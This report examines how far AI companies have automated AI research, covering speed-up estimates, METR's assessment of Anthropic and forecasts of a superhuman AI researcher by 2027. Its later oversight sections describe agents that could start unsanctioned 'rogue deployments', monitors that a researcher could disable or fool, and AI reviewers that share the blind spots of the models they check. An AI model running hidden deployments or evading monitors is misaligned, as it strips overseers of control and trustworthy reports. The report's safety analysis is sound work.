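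They estimated σ from the staff and computing power of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This gave a σ of 2.58, which suggests that thinking can replace computing quite easily. But progress may depend instead on how many experiments a company can run at nearly the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to pay. On this assumption, the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

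Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations and had to guess some of the figures. Based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10%.

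Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this bottleneck mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models, but researchers can already predict some results from very small ones, and AI researchers might find better ways to do so. Ho and Whitfill considered an intermediate case with σ equal to 1, in which a shortage of chips slows research without stopping it. In that case, their estimates of r fall to a third of the values used in the 17-month calculation, and all of them are below 1.

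A shortage of chips could prevent endless acceleration but still allow a large speed-up. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* examines a formula equivalent to a σ of about 0.83. With this formula, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast. If thinking and computing have equal weight, a thousand times as many researchers would make progress about ten times as fast. If σ is actually close to zero, extra researchers would hardly speed up progress at all.

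Companies could also buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe an economic loop in which better AI earns more money, which pays for more computing power. This loop is already operating, but it is slower than a loop that needs only software.

### Data, and tasks that resist automation

AI has learned mostly from internet text and human demonstrations. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. People may also struggle to demonstrate tasks that AI does better than they do. In mathematics and coding, models can avoid both problems by attempting a task, checking the answer and learning from the result. Much of AI research allows this kind of practice, since an AI can change some training code and soon measure whether it runs faster, while a biologist may have to wait months for the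 result of an experiment.

Automated research could therefore improve AI very quickly at AI research and much more slowly at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues call this an acceleration in narrow capabilities and think it is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would still meet the condition for acceleration, because AI only needs to get better at the skills used in research. The gains might also spread to other skills if, for example, an AI trying only to improve its test scores discovered a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

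Even if time horizons must eventually become infinite, as some argue, an infinite time horizon on METR's test would show only that a system was perfectly reliable at the kinds of tasks in the test (Ord 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*). The system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

Some research tasks may also be hard to automate. Suppose AI does 90% of the work instantly, while people do the remaining 10% at their usual speed. Research can then go at most ten times as fast. Raising the automated share to 99% would lift the limit to 100 times, so continued acceleration requires people's share to keep shrinking. Chan and colleagues cite a July 2026 paper in which Tom Davidson and others found that sufficiently fast automation could, in principle, overcome this obstacle. But the paper's model also included automated hardware research, so it only indirectly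 supports the possibility of an explosion driven by software alone. Nobody has good data on which tasks will be hardest to automate.

Uneven automation could produce what Cunningham and colleagues call growth spurts. If training a model required two equally expensive processes and AI could improve only one, even making that process free would only halve the total cost. Progress would surge, then stall until AI could improve the other process too.

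Some evidence suggests that AI uses up the easy improvements quickly. In July 2026, METR published a study by Cunningham and colleagues in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Spending on human researchers kept producing improvements for longer. The study covered only one task, and the agents' results came from a single run, so it is weak evidence of how later models would do.

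### Long training runs

The largest training runs can take three months or more, no matter how skilled the researchers are. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could avoid this delay by repeatedly improving the same model through post-training. More efficient training would also let them reach a given level of ability sooner. Eth and Davidson similarly argue that better algorithms could keep shortening both training runs and experiments. Nobody knows how much either approach could help.

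Ord points out that the usual formula treats improvement as continuous, but an AI has to finish an improvement before anyone can use it to make the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. When r is above 1, the usual formula predicts that A will become infinite by a certain date. Ord proves that this can't happen if the generation time has a minimum, however large the improvement in each generation. Only a finite number of generations can fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount.

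Ord illustrates this with a simple model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the model, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. The faster computers double the researchers' own speed, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. After four years, the speed becomes infinite. If no doubling can take less than a month, the speed never becomes infinite, but after about four years it is doubling every month, a 4,096-fold improvement each year.

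This makes infinite growth much less likely, though hardly anyone in the debate expected it. Ord thinks growth in a plausible explosion would speed up as AI shortened the generation time, continue at a fast but steady rate once that time could shrink no further, and then level off as AI approached some limit. That limit might be far below the best intelligence that physics allows. But Ord warns that even a steady tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress each year and many of the same dangers.

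### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure how close AI is to "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in staff or computing power. Their condition does not assume full automation, so they could apply it to present-day systems. It multiplies three quantities:

r × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of software on AI capability) > 1

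They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. They set r at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs had both been growing about threefold a year. Past results suggested a value of 6.5 for the effect of software on capability. The remaining quantity must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least about 15%.

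When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. By 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a fourfold gain would work out to about 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high. Research also needs inputs other than engineering, so speeding up engineers raises research output by less than the engineers' own speed-up. Correcting for both would put the true figure further below the threshold. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and the latest improvements have probably helped more than the earlier ones. Chan and colleagues conclude that gains from newer systems are likely approaching the threshold.

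The threshold depends on r. If r were 1.9, the highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, each point would need to add only 8%, and AI would already have passed the threshold. If r were 0.6, each point would need to add 26%. The calculation does not establish whether AI has passed the threshold, but it does show what companies would have to measure. A better estimate would require knowing how they divide their research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers, which they have not published.

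Ord shows that whether growth becomes infinite depends on the entire future relationship between capability and progress, so no measurement over a limited period, however precise, can confirm it or rule it out. Forecasters have been cautious. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey that METR published in August 2025, which asked whether the growth of effective compute, a combined measure of software and computing power, would accelerate threefold by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster, a person with an excellent forecasting record, gave it 8%.

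### From fast research to power in the world

Even if automated research became ten times as fast, an AI could gain power outside the laboratory only if people gave it control over important things or it seized that control. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in the same month as AI 2027, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world only as people learned to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that AI is like a separate species, and expect its use to lag far behind its invention, particularly in fields where safety is critical.

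In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) develop this position. They consider advanced AI transformative and want better evidence about whether it can improve itself, but they argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit its effects more than its capabilities will. They call the opposing view, that superintelligence will easily overcome such obstacles, "technological determinism" and attribute it to many heads of AI companies.

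In AI 2027, by contrast, governments quickly hand power to AI because it is so useful and they fear that their rivals will do so first. The case for slower effects is most convincing where work is physical or regulated. Chan and colleagues accept that even generally superhuman AI might not greatly accelerate technological progress as a whole, because scientific experiments, supplies of specialised materials and legal approval all take time. Local opposition is another obstacle, and it stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues. If automated research still needs more chips, such opposition could slow the research itself.

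Slow institutions can be dangerous too, because defences often depend on them more than attacks do. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI that helps design both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. In computer security, attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI, but a company that takes weeks to approve a fix would still be exposed.

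Institutional delay therefore helps most at the last step toward a takeover, by making it harder for AI systems to gain power that people can't take back. It does much less to protect oversight inside an AI company, because the company can give a new model research work on the day it finishes training. A hospital might take ten years to trust the same model with patients. That delay would give people more time to discover that the model was misaligned, but the model would be helping to design its successors from the start.

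## 2026: how much AI research has been handed to AI

There are at least four ways to measure how far a company has automated AI research: the share of its code that AI writes, the share of its research tasks that AI leads, how much AI speeds up its researchers' work, and how much AI speeds up its overall AI progress. People often confuse these measures, but they can differ greatly.

Suppose a company's researchers spend half their time writing code, and AI then takes over all the coding and does it instantly. AI still leads none of the research, because people plan and direct every project. The researchers can get at most twice as much done, since the other half of their work takes as long as before. If algorithmic progress depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments, doubling the labour makes it about 1.4 times as fast (the square root of 2). Computing power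 for training still grows at its usual rate, so if algorithms account for half of AI progress, the overall pace is only 1.2 times normal.

The table compares this example with the latest figures for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

| Measure | Example | Anthropic | Basis for Anthropic's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code that AI writes | 100% | Over 90% (September 2026) | The company's own count |
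| Share of research that AI leads | 0% | 26% (August 2026) | Ratings by the company's own models |
| Speed-up of researchers' labour | 2 times | Perhaps 10 times (autumn 2026) | Staff reports and a rough calculation |
| Overall pace of progress | 1.2 times | About 2 times (October 2026) | An outside assessment, mainly of test scores and internal data |

### Who writes the code and who leads the research

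Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026. The share had been a few per cent before February 2025, when Anthropic introduced Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run code by itself. In a securities filing that Infobae reported on in October 2026, Anthropic put the share for September at more than 90%.

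The typical Anthropic engineer also added 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the filing gave a figure of more than 45 times for the third quarter. Anthropic warned that lines of code measure quantity and that the 8-fold increase almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

Neither figure shows who decided what to write. Claude gets credit for all the code whether an engineer plans every step and Claude fills in the details, or the engineer gives it a vague goal and comes back the next day to a finished program.

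In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, so the ratings may overstate Claude's role in a way that outsiders can't check. Claude could also be responsible for much less than 26% of the progress if it mostly leads routine projects while people lead the most important ones.

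Claude is much better at carrying out research than at choosing it. Anthropic asks each model it releases to speed up some code that trains a small AI. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview could make it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. But Anthropic had chosen the goal and how to measure success.

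Claude agents also worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97%, with 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment, but people had again chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

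Anthropic also tried to test Claude's judgement about what to do next. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a person had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether Claude or the person made the better choice. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. This doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when they went wrong. The researchers might also have chosen better on a second try.

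### Why researchers misjudge their own speed

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with working without AI. The median answer was about 4 times as much. Anthropic found large gains plausible but thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

Ryan Greenblatt was more sceptical. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he explained that a literal fourfold speed-up of labour would require AI to be as useful as letting every employee do four hours of work in each hour, including time spent in meetings and thinking. He considered this very unlikely.

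Developers have been wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial in which it randomly decided whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each task. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it (uncertainty range 2% to 39%). Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, attributes this partly to their inexperience with AI, which is probably no longer a problem at Anthropic.

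METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The original developers now took 18% less time with AI than without it, and the new ones took 4% less. Both estimates had wide uncertainty ranges that included a small slowdown.

METR thought these results probably understated the benefit of AI. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had kept some tasks out of the trial. One developer avoided submitting jobs that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. As AI became more useful, it therefore became difficult to repeat the trial that had shown how badly people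 estimate their own speed.

METR (2026) then tried a cheaper method. It collected 5,305 records of seven staff members working with Claude Code in January 2026, and an AI judge estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. These estimates were about 1.5 to 13 times the time people had actually spent. The records cover only work that people chose to do with Claude Code, so the result doesn't measure how much faster they did their jobs overall.

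A person can also save time without producing much of value. If AI lets a researcher make ten charts in the time one used to take, the team may still need only two. METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately in a larger survey of people who use AI at work.

Such problems are particularly serious when a company uses a staff survey to argue that its AI is safe. METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used this way in February and found it provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that conclusion on other evidence.

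### What eight times as much code implies

Kwa tried to estimate the speed-up without asking anyone how productive they felt. The calculation starts with Anthropic's eightfold increase in code and assumes that the new code is as good as the old and that AI helps with nothing else. In its simplest form:

Speed-up of labour = (increase in code)^(share of time that researchers used to spend coding)

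If researchers used to spend half their time coding, the speed-up is 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

The formula makes an assumption about how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other research work, such as thinking about results. Kwa found that changing this assumption made little difference to the estimated speed-up of researchers' labour. If extra code is worth little without extra thinking, researchers would spend less time coding, so AI must have made them about 23 times as fast at it to produce eight times as much code. They would have much more time to think, and their labour would speed up by a factor of 2.75. If extra code can replace much of the thinking, researchers would spend most of their time coding, and AI need only have made them 4.8 times as fast at it. Their labour would then speed up by a factor of 2.9.

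The quality of the code matters more. Kwa found that the speed-up falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI helps less with important code than with routine code. Developers in METR's 2025 trial also wrote longer code when they could use AI. Kwa used a rough central estimate of this effect to reduce the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold, which gave a speed-up of between 1.8 and 2.1. People may also write code they barely need because writing it now takes so little effort. Kwa's colleagues, for example, have used AI to build a tool that draws the connections between all the tasks in a project.

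Kwa estimated about 2.5, but noted that others at METR disagreed with the assumptions and conclusion. If AI also speeds up work other than coding, the true figure would be higher.

Anthropic's later figure of 45 times as much code is much harder to interpret. The simple formula would give a 6.7-fold speed-up. But the result now depends heavily on whether code can replace thinking, and the two cases Kwa compared would give about 3.7 and 12. The value of the code also seems unlikely to have risen more than fivefold from one quarter to the next.

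### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was still well short of doubling the overall pace of its progress. In its public risk report in August, it called the speed-up significant but put it at less than 2 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an unpublished version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the unpublished version.

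METR had seen this document during a much larger investigation, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. METR spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic between mid-August and late October, with a team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic let it use Claude for free for the work. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict checked the person's work.

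On November 5, METR published its conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the best scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the interval doesn't cover every choice about how to analyse the scores, and other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Anthropic's models are also getting close to the maximum score on many of the tests, which makes further improvement harder to measure.

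The data included models that Anthropic had not released. Someone who looked only at public models could conclude that Anthropic had made a single jump with Mythos and then returned to its usual pace. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the unreleased models made this explanation much less convincing.

When METR included models from all developers, the rise was only 1.4 times as fast as before. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, so that some of its acceleration was catching up. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to the tests than its rivals do. If the first explanation is right, the figure of 1.9 overstates how much faster Anthropic's research has become.

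METR guessed that AI caused most of the present acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. It thought other causes had probably contributed to the early part of the acceleration, in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not one of them.

If AI helps researchers think of more ideas, a company has good reason to buy more chips to test them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, calculated that accounting for the extra chips would reduce AI's share of the acceleration to less than 50%. Suppose that labour and computing power for experiments are about equally important, and that both triple. Algorithmic progress becomes three times as fast, but without the extra chips, the added labour would have made it only about 1.7 times as fast.

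Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR saw important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts, but could not describe them publicly. Anthropic's reason, as quoted by METR, was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and reveal which of them depended on redacted evidence. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and making its models more capable.

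Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points, including the 80%. The hidden evidence may be stronger than the public evidence, as Mowshowitz infers, but METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR also acknowledged that criticising a company's redactions could affect whether companies give it access in future.

METR's estimate concerns tasks with clear instructions and answers, and METR was unsure how far it applied to other work. Some news coverage made the result sound broader. AP (2026), for example, reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers had seen "signs of life". So far, the acceleration has happened with people still directing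 the most important research.

Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold, but agreed that the models posed little risk of catastrophe.

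### From a doubled pace to tenfold labour

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Ajeya Cotra estimated how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her calculation has three steps.

1. **From overall progress to algorithms.** The growth of training compute has not sped up, so algorithmic progress must have more than doubled to double the overall pace. If algorithms normally account for half of progress, they must now advance 3 times as fast, because the average of 3 and 1 is 2. If they account for two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

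2. **From algorithms to labour.** Cotra assumed that labour and computing power for experiments are about equally important, and that only labour has sped up. Algorithmic progress then rises with the square root of labour, so labour must have become between 2² and 3² times as productive, or 4 to 9 times.

3. **Harder ideas.** Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Before AI helped much, companies made up for this by hiring more people and buying more chips. Staff numbers are still growing at roughly the old rate, so AI must provide a larger and larger speed-up just to keep progress at its new pace. After several months of this, Cotra guessed that the necessary speed-up had reached about 10 times.

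Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to a bubble in which researchers experience ten days for every day that passes outside. Such a speed-up would be far more useful than hiring ten times as many people.

Small changes in the starting figure change the result a lot, mainly because of the squaring. The next table repeats the first two steps for the range of figures that would not have surprised METR, assuming AI caused all of the acceleration and algorithms normally account for half of progress.

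| Overall pace | Algorithmic progress | Speed-up of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 5.8 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

The assumption about computing power for experiments matters just as much. If algorithmic progress is 3 times as fast but Anthropic has twice as much computing power for experiments as it would otherwise have had, labour needs to be only 4.5 times as productive, which is close to what its staff reported in March.

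Cotra found some support for a tenfold speed-up in informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who now say that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. But her calculation could easily have given 3 or 20, so the match is not very strong evidence. The METR trial is also a good reason to be careful with people's reports of their own speed. Kwa's estimate of 2.5 doesn't directly contradict hers, because it covered only help with coding in the spring, before Anthropic's latest models.

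### The forecasts return to 2027

On November 10, five days after METR published its assessment, the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. If the pace of progress had doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase on a logarithmic scale, the speedup from AI would be about the same (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74).

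In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's own model, Kokotajlo's, gave this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. Mowshowitz was less surprised by METR's findings. He thought they were consistent with what both OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying, and noted that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Lifland and colleagues calculated that a speed-up of 1.7 times put reality five months ahead of AI 2027, but the size of the lead depends on the method of comparison. Under the simple formula in the original scenario, an overall pace of 1.7 corresponds to a progress multiplier of 2.4. In the scenario, OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027, so by that formula reality would be roughly on schedule.

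All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 if companies don't deliberately slow down. Such an AI would let a company do without human researchers. In August, Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

They used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

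| Method | Main assumption | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's ability to choose good research keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Labour speed-up | The speed-up that staff report keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | AI keeps taking over Anthropic's research tasks at the recent rate | Late 2027 |
| Speed-up per index point | Each point on the capabilities index keeps adding more research speed than the last | July or December 2027 |
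| Tom Davidson's simple model | Better software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Only simulated futures that match METR's findings count | February 2027 |

Most of these methods leave out the acceleration that would come from further automation, so the true date could be earlier. The six methods are not independent, because they rely heavily on METR's assessment and Anthropic's own figures, and an error in either could move several dates at once. If AI caused only half of a doubling, as Tadepalli's calculation suggests, it contributed a factor of about 1.4 instead of 1.7. If the figure for all developers is the right one and AI caused 80% of it, the factor would be 1.3.

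The earliest date in the table is one of the least secure. Lifland and colleagues got it by keeping only the simulated futures in which AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in November 2026. Few simulations had reached that level, so the forecast depends on combinations of assumptions that the group had considered unlikely three months earlier. When the group also required the simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later. They looked for the reason their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion. They published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and they warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main result.

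A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would not necessarily cause an intelligence explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers METR's assessment strong evidence that AI will soon automate all AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. More capable AI has recently added a great deal to researchers' labour, which makes the feedback loop between better AI and faster research look stronger than he had thought. He also argues that if chips for experiments were severely scarce, extra labour alone could not have nearly doubled the pace of progress. This argument assumes that growth in computing power did not also speed up, which Tadepalli disputes. Davidson still thinks a chip shortage could slow progress later.

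But Davidson also expects full automation to make AI progress two or three times as fast even if it never accelerates further, and he doesn't think people could handle that.

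## 2026: how much of the work people still check

Anthropic reported that by June 2026, Claude was producing so much code that human review had become a new bottleneck. A company in this position can make its models wait for human reviewers, have people review less of the models' work, or have other AI systems review it. Waiting sacrifices much of the speed that made automation attractive.

### How people lose track of the work

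The simplest problem with checking AI agents' work is its volume. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), AI agents in the company's research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days in mid-August for every day a person worked. Before June, the agents had worked less in total than the people.

Reviewers' comments on open-source projects are public, so outsiders can measure whether people are keeping up with the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) covers more than 2,000 software projects run by AI developers or related to AI. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the typical regular contributor's code output nearly tripled (up 183%). Reviewers' comments per line fell to 46% of the earlier rate on changes with no detectable use of AI, and to 36% on changes with signs of it. Multiplying the two trends gives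 very roughly the same number of comments per contributor as before, spread over far more code.

People still reviewed most changes. The human review rate stayed near 80% where Bodkin and colleagues detected no AI. It was typically about 8 percentage points lower where they detected AI, but that gap disappeared when they weighted results by contributor. For accounts that submit hundreds of changes with automated tools, the rate fell from about 50% to below 30%, or to about 40% in projects active throughout. Fewer review comments might also mean that the code had improved or that AI tools had already caught the obvious problems. Review habits inside AI companies may also differ.

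Speed causes a separate problem, because other work builds on a result while someone is still checking it. If a reviewer takes two days to discover that an experiment was faulty, human researchers may have done two more days of work that relies on it, while AI agents working ten times as fast may have done the equivalent of twenty. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic explained that the work would be slow for people because they struggle to hold so much unfamiliar context in their heads. That would also make the fixes hard for anyone to check.

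People may also lose the practice they need to judge the work. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers used AI while learning a new programming library. AI use left them worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding bugs, and on average it did not save them significant time. These developers were learning something new, so the experiments don't show that experts forget what they already know. But experts may stop keeping up with new code. OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

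People may not need to read an AI agent's code if they can judge the results without it. Programmers rarely read the machine instructions that a compiler produces from their code, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* uses programming languages as an example of how automation can let people manage more complicated work. But compilers rarely make mistakes, and they translate instructions a programmer has already written, while an AI agent with a vague goal makes many decisions that nobody has specified.

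In the six months before OpenAI's September report, its researchers still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. But Bodkin and colleagues point out that such figures don't show whether a researcher understood the code or only saw that the result was wrong.

### Adding an AI reviewer

An OpenAI researcher who writes under the name roon said that staff had "really no choice but to ask another astra" to read the output of the company's GPT-6 Astra model. At Anthropic, Claude reviews proposed changes before they enter the company's codebase. Anthropic estimated that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

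An AI reviewer helps less if it has the same blind spots as the AI that wrote the code. Suppose a team has 50 hours a week for reviewing, and each change takes half an hour to read properly. At first, the company makes 100 changes a week and the team reads them all. If 5 changes contain a serious fault and a careful reader catches 80% of such faults, the team catches 4 and misses 1.

AI then raises output tenfold, to 1,000 changes a week, with the same rate of faults. The team can read only 10% of the changes. If it picks them at random, it will see about 5 of the 50 faults and catch 4, as before. The other 46 will get through, up from 1 a week.

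The company now adds an AI reviewer that reads every change and catches 80% of the faults in a standard test. If its errors are independent of the author's, it misses 10 of the 50 faults. The team finds about 1 of those, so about 9 get through.

But the author and the reviewer may be copies of the same model. The author will already have fixed many of the faults it could detect, so most of those left may be ones that a copy can't detect either. Suppose that 30 of the 50 faults are of this kind. The reviewer catches none of these and 80% of the other 20, so it misses 34. The team finds about 3 of those, and 31 get through.

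| Who checks the work | Changes per week | Share that people read | Serious faults | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100% | 5 | 1 |
| People | 1,000 | 10% | 50 | 46 |
| People and an AI reviewer with independent errors | 1,000 | 10% | 50 | 9 |
| People and an AI reviewer that shares 60% of the author's faults | 1,000 | 10% | 50 | 31 |
| People and an AI reviewer that shares all of the author's faults | 1,000 | 10% | 50 | 46 |

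These numbers are invented, but they show how a good test score can mislead a company. If the standard test contains faults made by people, the reviewer may catch 80% of them whether or not it shares the AI author's blind spots. Anthropic's estimate of a third has a similar weakness, because the company says its engineers wrote the code behind those incidents. The estimate is good evidence that Claude catches mistakes people miss, but not that it catches Claude's own mistakes.

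A company can do better than in this example by choosing which changes people read. If half of the serious faults were in 100 changes that affect training or monitoring, a team that read only those would catch 20 faults instead of 4, even without an AI reviewer. The company could also use another developer's AI as a reviewer, since it might miss different faults than the company's own AI does.

### Faults that reach the next model

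Faults in AI research can be harder to repair than faults in ordinary software because they can become part of a trained model. Bodkin and colleagues warn that removing them may then require expensive retraining, if anyone detects them at all. The model may already be helping to build its successor, and Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models could become more frequent and less understood as each generation helps build the next.

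Models also help produce the evidence that people use to judge them. For example, Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of its most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, but another copy of Claude decided which attempts had succeeded. If both copies overlook the same errors, the judge will count some faulty code as a success, and the reported rate will be too high.

### What outside reviewers found

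Few outsiders can examine any of this, but METR has had some of the best access. For its Frontier Risk Report, which covered February and March 2026, it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. But they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company had made shutting it down a priority. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible in the following months.

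The companies' protection therefore depended partly on what they could do once they suspected a problem, and they still needed a way to detect one. METR thought that monitoring the most advanced models' reasoning was likely to work, because the models still relied on reasoning in ordinary language for hard tasks. In AI 2027, OpenBrain loses this advantage in March 2027. Real monitoring systems had also caught many instances of harmful behaviour, though their quality varied. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic could disable or fool its monitors with modest effort, but would have been caught almost immediately if the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes.

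In its May review of Anthropic's risk report, METR criticised the staff survey and objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. METR still accepted that the risk was very low, because later evidence suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in key fields. That is a good reason to consider this model safe, but it doesn't show that Anthropic could oversee a model that could automate such research.

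### Measuring oversight directly

Chan and colleagues propose 14 indicators of research automation and its effects. Six are particularly relevant to whether people still control the work.

| Indicator | What a company would record | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
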